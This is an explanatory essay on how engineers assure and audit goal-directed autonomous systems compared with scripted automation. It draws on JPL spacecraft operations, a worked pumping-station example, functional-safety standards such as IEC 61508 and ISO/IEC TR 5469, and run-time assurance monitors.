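# Assurance and audit of goal-directed autonomous systems compared with scripted automation

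## Scripts, goals and the meaning of assurance

In scripted automation, people write every step and branch before the system runs. People give a goal-directed system a result to achieve, and it chooses its own actions as it runs. A timer that opens a valve at six each morning is scripted, while a program that works out when to open the valve so that a reservoir never runs low is goal-directed. An AI agent is a goal-directed system in which a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, chooses the actions and carries them out through software tools.

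An engineer can read a script in advance and approve or reject each step. When a system receives a goal instead, the steps do not yet exist when it is approved, so confidence in the system has to rest on something other than reading them. Engineers use the term "assurance" for confidence that is justified by evidence, but they disagree about what the evidence should be.

### Command sequences and goals in spaceflight

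Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and flies robotic spacecraft, worked out the distinction in detail in the 2000s because their usual method of control, command sequencing, was under strain. A sequence is a list of timed commands, such as firing a thruster at a stated second and shutting it off two seconds later. Operators predict the state the spacecraft should be in after the sequence and compare the prediction with the measurements that come back. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the two match, operators can be highly confident that the sequence ran as it should.

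This method does not suit rovers well. Nobody can predict how much time and energy a Mars rover will need to reach a target, because the looseness of the ground is unknown until the rover drives over it. *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* (Barrett, Knight and colleagues, 2004) reports that the operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers therefore had to digest the results of one sequence and write the next while the rover slept through the Martian night, on a 24.6-hour cycle.

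JPL's alternative was to send goals. *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (Dvorak, Gersh and colleagues, 2006) defined a goal as an explicit, verifiable expression of what the operator or customer intends. The operator states what should happen, and the system chooses how to achieve it. The definition also covers flight rules, the standing restrictions on a spacecraft's operation, so goals can express prohibitions as well as objectives.

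JPL's *MDS Architecture*, which describes the laboratory's Mission Data System software, defines a goal more technically, as a set of limits, for a stated period, on the software's running estimate of some physical quantity, such as a temperature. Barrett and his co-authors worked through an example in which an operator asks for ten minutes of data transmission. The transmitter works only when warm, so the software adds a goal to hold the temperature between 10 and 20 °C for those ten minutes, another to bring the temperature into that range beforehand, and a requirement that the heater be on. It then tries to fit all of these onto a timeline. If one clashes with an existing goal, say to keep the same part between 0 and 5 °C, the software undoes its last choice and tries another. The heater comes on 900 seconds before transmission starts, although nobody wrote a command to turn it on then.

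Unlike a command, a goal also persists. The architecture lets the control system check throughout the interval whether the temperature is in range, and respond if it is not. Fixed automation lacks this ability. The computer scientist Goodrich and his co-authors noted that "automation" is commonly used to mean fixed patterns of action that a machine carries out whether or not they have the desired effect. Dvorak made a related point in a 2008 comparison of the two methods, whose abstract appears in JPL's *Publications*. Command sequencing sends the spacecraft only commands, while the objectives and the limits that protect the spacecraft remain in the planning process on the ground. Goal-based operation also sends the objectives, which onboard software can use to monitor progress and handle faults.

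Goals make some checking easier. A reviewer who reads "10 to 20 °C for ten minutes" knows what the operator wanted, whereas a reviewer with a page of timed heater commands has to guess. But a reviewer who sees only the goal does not know in advance which steps the system will take, a difficulty JPL's engineers saw early. *Goal-based Operations* (Ingham, 2006) cites two missions as early steps towards this way of operating. Software called Remote Agent had planned tasks on board the Deep Space One probe, and the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 had checked its images for cloud and replanned its observations. The paper lists how to assure the reliability of goal-based operations as an open question. Seventeen years later, Castano and colleagues still counted users' trust among the most significant barriers to full adoption, although by then an automated planner on the ground was helping to schedule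 the Perseverance rover's days.

### A pumping station with two controllers

The same contrast is easier to see in a simpler hypothetical example. A water pumping station has two pumps, A and B, that fill one storage tank, and its owner can choose between two controllers.

One controller is a script that covers an eight-hour shift. At the start, it branches on four conditions: whether the tank is less than 70 percent full, whether the cheap night tariff applies, whether pump A is available and whether pump B is available. Halfway through, it branches on two more: whether the level has dropped below 65 percent and whether it has risen above 85 percent. Six yes/no branches allow at most 2^6 = 64 paths. Some cannot occur, since a tank cannot be below 65 and above 85 percent at once. An engineer can list all 64 in a spreadsheet and review them with the operators in an afternoon.

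The other controller receives the goal of keeping the tank between 60 and 90 percent full at the least energy cost. Every 15 minutes it picks one of three pump settings (off, one pump, both pumps). Eight hours contain 32 choices, so there are 3^32 possible schedules, or about 1.9 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million schedules every second would take roughly 59 years to check them all.

The goal itself is short enough to write down exactly. Let L(t) be the tank level at step t, u(t) the pump setting, q(u) the water which that setting adds, d(t) the customers' demand, e(u) the energy that the setting uses and p(t) the price of energy. Then:

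- the level follows L(t+1) = L(t) + q(u(t)) − d(t);
- every L(t) must lie between 60 and 90;
- the total cost, the sum of p(t) × e(u(t)) over the 32 steps, should be as small as possible.

Checking any one schedule against the band takes 32 additions and 32 comparisons, but nobody can know at approval time which schedule to check, because that depends on the level, the forecast demand and the prices on the day. The figure of 1.9 quadrillion counts the schedules the controller could choose and gives little indication of which it will choose. Many of them would drain or overfill the tank, and a working controller rejects those.

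Scripts can also have a large number of paths. A script with 40 yes/no branches has up to 1.1 trillion. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes automation as predictable and amenable to exhaustive testing, which is fair for the 64-path script but optimistic for a large one. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, noted that code which tries to anticipate every scenario becomes very hard to develop and validate as the combinations multiply. Even in a large script, though, somebody wrote each branch, and a reviewer can ask why it is there. A reviewer of the goal-directed controller can read the goal, the model of the tank and the search procedure, but can't ask the author of tonight's schedule to explain it, because no person wrote it.

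A thermostat is a borderline case, because one could describe it as having the goal of a steady temperature. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, accept that description but see no benefit in it, because a thermostat's behaviour is so simple. The same applies to a float switch in a tank. Describing a device by its goals becomes useful once it has enough options that a list of its responses no longer explains what it does.

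### Choosing, learning and varying

A system is goal-directed if it chooses its actions at run time. People often confuse this property with learning from data or giving different outputs for the same input, but a system can have any one of the three without the others.

The separation is clearest in a classical planner, a program that searches a written model of possible actions and their effects until it finds a combination of actions that reaches the goal. JPL's planner searched models that engineers had programmed by hand, backing up from dead ends, and learned nothing from data. A planner that searches in a fixed order returns the same plan whenever it starts from the same model, goal and state. The goal-directed pump controller is a system of this kind.

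Scripts can also have the other two properties. A script might use an image classifier trained on data to detect a person near the machinery, then follow a fixed branch without choosing its own actions. A script whose parts run in parallel can respond differently to identical inputs, depending on which part finishes first. Pecheur treated this as a separate problem from adaptation and the range of possible situations, because one successful test run does not guarantee that the next will succeed. His example was Remote Agent, a goal-directed system that locked up within hours of taking control of Deep Space One in May 1999 because of a timing coincidence that had never occurred in a year of testing.

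| System | Chooses actions at run time | Learned from data | Can vary on the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-path pumping script | No | No | No |
| Script with a trained image classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Script with parallel parts and variable timing | No | No | Yes |
| Classical planner with a fixed search order | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent built on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Usually |

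Definitions of autonomy differ across the field. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence research laboratory, defines autonomy as a characteristic of systems that use AI to determine their own course of action. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines it as the ability to achieve goals independently of external control, states that autonomy is not the same as AI, and lists learning separately from planning. A 2021 NASA article on spacecraft guidance distinguishes autonomy from automation. It says that automation needs commands, such as a preplanned set of instructions, and that a system can be automated without being autonomous. NASA's usage is more helpful for assurance because it does not assume how the system makes its choices, though the term "goal-directed" avoids the disagreement over definitions.

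Each property undermines a different kind of evidence. If a system chooses its steps at run time, reviewers cannot check them in advance. If its behaviour varies, one test is a weaker guide to the next. If it learns, reviewers have no written rules to read, and Dstl points out that the training data then becomes a partial statement of the requirements. A system with all three properties is the hardest to assure. Lin and Logsdon (2026), in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a review from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, judge complete specification and exhaustive testing impractical for behaviour that is learned and depends on context, in a system that continually reacts to its surroundings. They add that evidence about a model does not automatically carry over to the system around it. The pump controller is an easier case because, although nobody can test every schedule,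 reviewers can read the three lines that define an acceptable one.

### The terms of assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in use. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard for the field's vocabulary, developers express assurance as claims supported by arguments and evidence. Dstl cautions that assurance is not a guarantee. It also wants developers to look for evidence against their system by trying to make it misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds none has not looked hard enough.

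Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. For the pumping station, verification would check that the level stays between 60 and 90 percent, and validation would check whether 60 percent leaves enough water to fight a fire. Both take a great deal of engineering effort even for conventional machines. According to NASA, design takes about 20 percent of the time on a typical spacecraft project, and verification and validation take the other 80 percent.

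Traditional projects use a chain of requirements that runs from a general statement of intent down to precise statements about components. Engineers test the components and use the results to argue that the system meets the original intent. Dstl observes that this chain is much less precise in AI-based systems, which makes the evidence harder to combine into a single assurance case. Some assurance work also shifts to after delivery. NASA has a category called operational assurance, which means confirming before or during operations that an autonomous system is running safely and without harming other systems.

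In an audit, someone independent of a system and the people responsible for it uses records to examine what they did against stated criteria. Assurance, by contrast, mostly concerns future behaviour. The two depend on each other, because a case for future safety is weak if nobody can establish afterwards whether its assumptions held.

A safety function exists to bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Suppose the tank has a float switch near the rim that cuts power to both pumps. The switch performs a safety function, but the controller that plans the night's pumping does not, even though a bad plan could cause a flood. A plant can therefore have a goal-directed controller and a safety function as simple as a switch, and much of the argument about such plants concerns how far the switch makes up for doubts about the controller.

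### What an auditor can ask

An audit of the script checks whether the approved steps ran. The auditor uses the approved version, the readings at each of the six branches and the log of pump commands. If the readings lead to path 23 and the log shows path 23, the script ran correctly. The auditor may still think path 23 is a poor idea, but the people who approved the script made that decision, and it is up to them to explain it.

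When a system is given goals instead of a script, there is no approved sequence of actions to compare with what it did. Spacecraft operators must instead work out what ran on board and why, according to Castano and colleagues. Small differences in the state of the spacecraft or its surroundings can lead to drastically different courses of action, all of them nominal because each correctly carries out the operators' intent. An unexpected action is therefore weak evidence of a fault. An acceptable result is also weak evidence that the system is healthy because, as Castano and colleagues warn, a planner can hide a failing component by planning around it. At the pumping station, pump B might wear until it delivers a fifth less water, and the goal-directed controller would run it longer to keep the level in the band. Under the scripted version, the level would have dropped and somebody would have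 noticed.

The auditor of the goal-directed controller must also ask whether the goal was right. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) cautions that people may be unable to state formally what they want, or to see all the trade-offs in it. The goal "least energy cost" tends to make the controller let the tank fall towards 60 percent whenever power is expensive. If a large fire breaks out while the tank is low, the town may run short of water even though the controller did exactly what its owner asked and the log of pump commands shows nothing wrong.

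Assurance also concerns the system's beliefs, meaning the stored estimates from which the software worked. For the pumps, these were the tank level, the forecast demand and the prices. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification, the check by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, must sometimes consider why a system acted as well as what it did. They contrast a car that speeds because it holds a wrong value for the speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident. Similarly, suppose both pumps start at two in the morning with the tank 80 percent full. The level sensor may have stuck at 62 percent, or the forecast may show heavy demand at six while power is cheap until five. The commands are the same in both cases, but in the first the sensor needs to be replaced.

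Finally, the auditor has to ask whether the choice was permitted and whether it was reasonable, and the answers can differ. In the case of the speeding car, Fisher and colleagues report that German law, when they wrote, forbade drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations, so a reasonable choice can still be forbidden. A permitted choice can also be unreasonable. For example, a controller that switches both pumps on and off every quarter of an hour to save a few pence might ruin the motors without breaking any written rule. To judge whether a choice was permitted, the auditor checks limits and authority, such as whether the operators had withdrawn pump B for maintenance. Judging whether it was reasonable means comparing it with the other options open at the time, given the estimates the system then held.

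There is some evidence that people can answer such questions. JPL ran a multi-day simulation in which spacecraft operators managed an autonomous probe on an imaginary tour of Neptune and its moon Triton, using mock-ups of tools for reconstructing the plan. Castano and colleagues report that the operators could command the probe effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. This is encouraging, but the designers were testing their own design, and no real spacecraft was at risk.

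### Five views of what should replace step-by-step review

One view is that people must specify every behaviour of a goal-directed system and trace each to a requirement, much as they would for a script. A second, more permissive view is that the system may choose freely inside a boundary that a separate mechanism enforces. A third is that safety belongs to the whole installation, including its equipment, staff and surroundings, and that developers must argue for it at that level. A fourth is that goals and beliefs should be explicit enough for people and software tools to check directly. The fifth is that each decision must leave a record from which an auditor can establish what the system did, on what grounds and with whose authority.

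## The view that every behaviour must be specified and traced

Engineers who build emergency shutdowns, railway signals and flight controls have long followed the rule that a component should not perform a safety function if nobody can specify how it should behave. This excludes most goal-directed systems from safety functions, so a goal-directed controller may run the pumps but may not replace the float switch.

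The main argument for the rule is that a tester can fail a system only by comparing what it did with a specification of what it should have done. People rely on a safety function when something else has already gone wrong, so it is not enough for the function to usually do something sensible.

Software strengthens the argument because its failures are harder to predict from past records than those of a relay, which wears out at random at a rate engineers can estimate from similar relays. A programming mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions recur, and an identical backup fails along with the original. The International Electrotechnical Commission calls these systematic failures and, in an overview of its safety standard, gives them as the reason it grades safety functions by level (IEC, 2022).

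Operating experience is a poor substitute for a specification when the required failure rate is very low. If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in ten million hours, an operator needs T = 3/λ, or 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. One installation would take about 3,400 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand installations would take a little over three years, provided that nobody changed the software during that time.

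Accident records give the rule some support. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The IEC reports that the primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for design and implementation. A defender of the rule would conclude that deciding what a system should do is the most dangerous step and should not be skipped. But the same figure shows how often people specify badly, and the sample is small and includes only systems that failed.

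### From hazard to test at the pumping station

Traceability means linking each requirement to the hazard behind it, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For the 64-path pumping script and the danger of a flood, the links might run as follows:

- **Hazard:** the tank overflows and floods the road below.
- **Safety requirement:** the pumps must stop before the water reaches the rim.
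- **Software requirement:** if the level is above 85 percent at the halfway check, both pumps must stay off for the rest of the shift.
- **Code:** the branch that compares the level with 85, and the command that follows it.
- **Tests:** runs with the level at 84.9, 85.0 and 85.1 percent, for each combination of available pumps.

An engineer who reads down the list checks whether each step is sufficient for the one before it. In this case, the software requirement is not sufficient to prevent an overflow. A tank that is 84 percent full passes the halfway check, but with four hours left it will overflow if the pumps raise the level by more than four percentage points an hour. No test of the code would reveal this, because the code meets the requirement. The engineer finds the gap by comparing the requirement with the hazard, and closes it with the float switch near the rim.

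Reading the links upwards, from branch to requirement, also finds branches that serve no requirement, which somebody must then justify or delete. The branch for the cheap night tariff, for example, leads to a requirement about cost and to no hazard. If the owner raises the threshold from 85 to 88 percent, the links show which tests to repeat and which hazard to reconsider.

### How reliable a safety function must be

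IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions performed by electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Standards for process plants, nuclear power and machinery are based on it. Under IEC 61508, engineers state what each safety function must do and how reliably. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150.

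*Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) calculates a safety function's required reliability from F, the frequency of the harmful event without the function, and Ft, the frequency people will tolerate. The function must reduce the risk by a factor of F/Ft, so its probability of failing when needed must be no more than Ft/F.

At the pumping station, F depends on the controller. Engineers may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10^-5 times an hour, or about once in 11 years, unless they have built it to the standard. Brown explains that this limit stops people from exaggerating the controller's merits to buy a cheaper safety system. If the owner will tolerate one flood in 2,000 years, the float switch must reduce the risk by a factor of about 175, so it may fail no more than once in every 175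 times the water reaches it.

The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the float switch falls in SIL 2. The table combines Brown's figures for functions that act on demand with the hourly rates in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
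| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The hourly rates apply to functions that work continuously, are needed more than once a year, or are needed more than twice as often as they are routinely tested for hidden faults.

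A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not a product, so "SIL 2 controller" means little until someone names the function. For hardware, engineers can compare the level's target failure rates with failure records. For software, the level mainly determines how demanding the development methods, including traceability, must be. A system whose behaviour nobody specified therefore has trouble qualifying even if it never fails, because much of the evidence concerns how people specified and built it.

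### Full coverage of the code

Civil aviation applies its own version of this discipline through DO-178C, the guidance on airborne software that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers give each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure. They derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, known as structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

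Suppose the pumping script starts both pumps if the tank is below 70 percent, pump A is available and pump B is available. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In one test, all three conditions hold and the pumps start. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the pumps do not start.

If the tests leave some code unrun, the developers have forgotten a test, forgotten a requirement or written code that serves no purpose. Measuring test coverage therefore helps find behaviour that nobody asked for. This works well for a script because the branches of its code correspond closely to its behaviour.

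That correspondence does not hold in a planner. The program behind the goal-directed pump controller might be a few dozen lines long. It tries a setting, predicts the next level, discards the schedule if the level leaves the band, adds up the cost and keeps the cheapest schedule. A handful of tests would run every line and satisfy MC/DC. They would show that the search works, but coverage would still be complete if someone had typed 6 percent instead of 60 as the lower limit.

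A mistake in the planner's model of the world can go undetected in the same way, even when every line of code works as intended. Suppose one pump raises the tank by 2 points every 15 minutes, and the model assumes that two pumps raise it by 4. They actually raise it by 3.4 because they share a pipe. After two hours of filling before the morning peak, the tank is 4.8 points lower than the planner predicted, and both pumps are already running.

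Traceability is more achievable than coverage here. A reviewer can link the 90 percent limit to the flood and the 60 percent limit to the reserve for fighting fires, and can check the pump figures against measurements. However, the reviewer cannot link tonight's schedule to a requirement that specifies it.

A neural network's behaviour is harder to specify and trace, because it lies in numerical weights that a training program derived from data. The most detailed treatment is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It considers which software techniques in IEC 61508 suit AI. Structural coverage still applies to the code that runs a network, but it is less informative than usual. Deep networks typically contain no branching statements, so a single input may run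 nearly all of the code.

Traceability is also weaker when training data replaces written requirements. According to TR 5469, developers will struggle to turn the safety goal "detect all pedestrians" into a complete list of cases, and might miss, for example, a person in a wheelchair. They also cannot always correct one fault at a time, because extra training data that reduces one risk may disturb what the network had learned about another. In conventional software, engineers usually design protections so that they can test each one separately.

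### How the standards now treat AI

According to TR 5469, some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and the mature ones do not cover it. A report on machinery from ISO (2021) covers machine learning that works within specific limits but excludes machine learning designed to act beyond them. A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI without changing the core requirements.

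TR 5469 replaces a general ban with two questions. One is how far engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I technology can go through development and review under the existing standards.
- Class II technology satisfies them only in part, but engineers know of additional methods that can make up the difference.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

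AI is also classified by how it is used. At usage level A it forms part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D it is kept separate enough to have no effect on the safety function. Class III technology is acceptable only at level D.

TR 5469 puts simple models in class I when engineers set their parameters by hand, because reviewers can assess the knowledge in them. The pump planner could plausibly qualify for class I because its goal is readable and its model is only three lines long. An AI agent built on a large language model looks more like class III, although the scheme leaves that open to argument. Cyber security agencies also advise operators of critical infrastructure against using language models for safety decisions.

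The scheme also departs from the strict view because it can allow a neural network in a safety function. In one worked example in TR 5469, a warehouse robot uses a network to estimate distances from camera images. Conventional software checks those distances and stops the robot if anything is too close. The network is class II technology at usage level A, so developers need extra evidence about its training data and performance. However, people have still specified that the robot must stop, and the network supplies a measurement rather than choosing among actions. The example is therefore a weak precedent for giving a goal-directed system the same role.

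Binding requirements are still in preparation. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is meant for use alongside the existing standards. Voting on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described TS 22440 as under development.

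The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. The draft scope of its first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, and class II software in combination with TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs such software. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its replacement. If this scope is adopted, the standard will still exclude technology that nobody knows how to assure, and the dispute will shift to the boundary between classes II and III.

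That dispute is likely to be difficult for AI agents. In the presentation *IEC TC 65*, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee on industrial automation, contrasts agents with the systems that classical safety methods assume. Agents can change roles, their incidents may not be reproducible, and engineers may have to retrain a whole model instead of patching a component. These are his opinions, not the committee's, but each point affects a step that traceability needs. For example, an engineer cannot link a failure to a line of code if the failure cannot be reproduced.

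### Where the excluded cases go

When a system is excluded from a safety function, the situations it might have handled still arise. Suppose a water main bursts at two in the morning. None of the script's 64 paths covers this, so an alarm wakes the duty operator, who has to decide what to do from a few readings. The operator's response is no more specified in advance than the planner's would have been.

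Aviation has depended on this arrangement for decades. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, explains that the current method assumes limited, deterministic automation and transfers control to the pilots when the automation cannot cope. The study concerns aircraft with smaller crews, which leave fewer people to take over. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) adds that handing control back to a person can be impracticable or unethical.

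People can also increase risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems too slow, unaware of black ice on the road. Yet the draft of IEC 61508 does not consider human factors in detail, even though it accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system. A strict rule for machines can therefore shift risk to people, the part of the installation for which the standard offers the least guidance.

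Requiring every behaviour to be specified and traced also means losing benefits that autonomy might bring. Alves and colleagues see potential for more autonomous aircraft to improve safety by removing human errors, and according to the proposal for TS 22440, gaps in the existing standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. These expectations do not show that a particular system would do better than the person it replaced. The established record is better for systems in restricted settings. McDermid and colleagues point to London's Docklands Light Railway, whose driverless trains have a good safety record on tracks controlled by barriers and signals. They conclude that autonomy calls for additions to established safety methods but does not overturn them.

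### A scripted layer beneath a freer controller

Defenders of the strict view can answer much of this objection by pointing to the pumping station, where a simple, fully specified switch sits beneath the goal-directed controller. TR 5469 includes similar designs, such as a conventional backup controller and a supervisor (a form of run-time monitor) that confines the AI to safe actions.

Flehmig and his co-authors apply the idea to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4 to 75 percent, and existing sensors show only the present concentration. Their AI system uses early readings to estimate the size of a leak, then forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates the forecast's uncertainty. This warning lets operators act early. If the concentration reaches the lower flammable limit, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops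 the pumps, whatever the AI has forecast.

The forecasts had an average error of about 0.018 in concentration, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on an open-ended channel because they found no open data for a ship's tank space. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the forecasting method than for its use at sea.

They place the system at usage level D, where it has no effect on the safety function. That seems generous, because the system exists to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469 gives a change in how often a plant's safety system has to act as an example of level C. The AI and the emergency shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both. Brown stresses the value of independent layers, where a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

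The pump controller shows why the frequency of calls matters. To save money, it fills the tank close to 90 percent while power is cheap. Suppose that forecast errors then raise the water to the float switch three times a year, instead of the once in 11 years assumed earlier. The hourly column of the table now applies, and one tolerable flood in 2,000 years equals 5.7 × 10^-8 dangerous failures an hour. The same switch must now meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. An owner who installs a controller with more freedom may therefore also need a more reliable safety function.

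A scripted layer also needs a safe state to move to. For an overflowing tank, the safe state is with the pumps off. For a tank that is running dry, cutting power to the pumps makes things worse, so the designer might add a rule that starts both pumps when the level falls below 55 percent. But if the level is low because a main has burst, that rule sends more water to the leak, while stopping the pumps leaves the town without water.

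## The view that free choice is acceptable inside an enforced boundary

The owner of a pumping station can tolerate a controller whose schedules nobody has reviewed if a float switch cuts the power at a set water level, whatever the controller commands. Run-time assurance generalises this arrangement. An unverified controller proposes each action, and a simple, verified monitor checks it. If the action could put the plant beyond recovery, a verified fallback takes over. People who favour this method do not need to know how the controller chooses its actions, as long as the boundary holds.

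The method has already saved a pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a person, and the system worked without any information about why he had stopped flying.

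### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

Run-time assurance grew partly out of a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

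Duplicate computers do not solve this problem. If three identical computers vote on each command and engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If engineers upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a newer controller runs while a simple, trusted one is on standby. The two may issue different commands as long as both respect the same safety limits. The team demonstrated this with a pole that falls over unless software keeps correcting its balance, and invited the audience to insert bugs while the software ran. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as another example. Its main flight controller is complex, but a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within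 the earlier design's limits.

The American standards body ASTM adapted the method for uncrewed aircraft in its standard F3269. The original edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only how the aircraft flies. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active and which may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It divides the work among five components:

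- The complex function is the unverified part, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the other safety components use them.
- The safety monitor decides which function should be in control.
- The switch passes on the output of exactly one function at a time.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

Every component except the complex function must reach the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. A person may act as the complex function or the recovery function.

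F3269 also distinguishes the predefined bounds from the trigger threshold. The bounds mark what the aircraft must never do, and if it crosses them, the whole arrangement has failed. The threshold lies inside the bounds, and crossing it only starts a recovery. Designers have to work out how far apart the two should be.

### Safe sets and the switching rule

Let x be the state of the plant, which for the tank means the water level and the current inflow. Let A be the set of allowed states, those that currently break no limit. A plant can be in an allowed state and still be unable to avoid breaking a limit later. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but its brakes cannot prevent the crash.

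Engineers therefore define a smaller set, S. A state x belongs to S if the plant stays in A forever when the fallback takes over in x and keeps control. Every later state on the fallback's path also belongs to S, because the rest of the path stays in A too.

At each check, the monitor predicts what will happen if the controller's proposed action runs until the next check. The switching rule is:

- if the plant would stay in A throughout and finish in S, the action goes ahead;
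- otherwise, the fallback takes over.

If the plant starts in S, it can never leave A. At every check, the monitor allows an action only if it predicts that the plant will end in S, and the fallback keeps the plant in S by definition. The argument assumes that the monitor's prediction is right but assumes nothing about the controller, so it holds equally for a classical planner, a neural network or an AI agent.

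For a simple plant, engineers can calculate S in advance. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it reaches a condition already known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. Hobbs and colleagues caution that longer simulations are more sensitive to errors, so designers have to balance how much to calculate in advance against how much to leave to the monitor.

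### How early the pumps must stop

Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the pumps deliver at most 200 cubic metres an hour. The flow takes three minutes to stop because the valve closes slowly to avoid a surge in the pipes. In the worst case, no customer is drawing water, so the tank still receives 200 × 3/60 = 10 cubic metres after the order to stop. The monitor must therefore give that order by the time the tank contains 990 cubic metres.

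Between 990 and 1,000, the tank has not yet overflowed, but if the pumps are running at full flow, nothing can prevent it. The limit depends on the inflow as well as the level. At half the flow, the monitor could wait until 995. If the pumps are already off at 995, the tank is safe, but starting them at full flow would make an overflow unavoidable.

This calculation assumes that the monitor watches continuously and the level sensor is exact. If the monitor checks every Δ minutes and the largest sensor error is e, the highest level at which it can safely act is 1,000 − 200 × (3 + Δ)/60 − e. A monitor that checks once a minute, using a sensor accurate to 5 cubic metres, must act by about 982 cubic metres. If it checks only when the planner chooses a new setting, every 15 minutes, it must act by 935. The planner's own band ends at 900, close enough that a modest forecast error could trigger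 the monitor. Checking more often therefore gives the planner more freedom without reducing safety.

The designer must also decide when to hand control back. If the pumps may restart as soon as the level falls below the limit, they could start and stop repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. At the station, that condition might be a level below 950.

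### What engineers must now prove and record

Engineers must prove that the monitor applies the rule correctly, the sensor is accurate enough and the flow stops within three minutes. They don't have to prove anything about the planner's 1.9 quadrillion schedules. The three claims are narrow, and the methods of the strict view, including the safety integrity levels, suit them well. But the proof no longer holds if any of the claims stops being true. If the valve ages and takes five minutes to close, a monitor set to 990 will let nearly 7 cubic metres spill over the rim.

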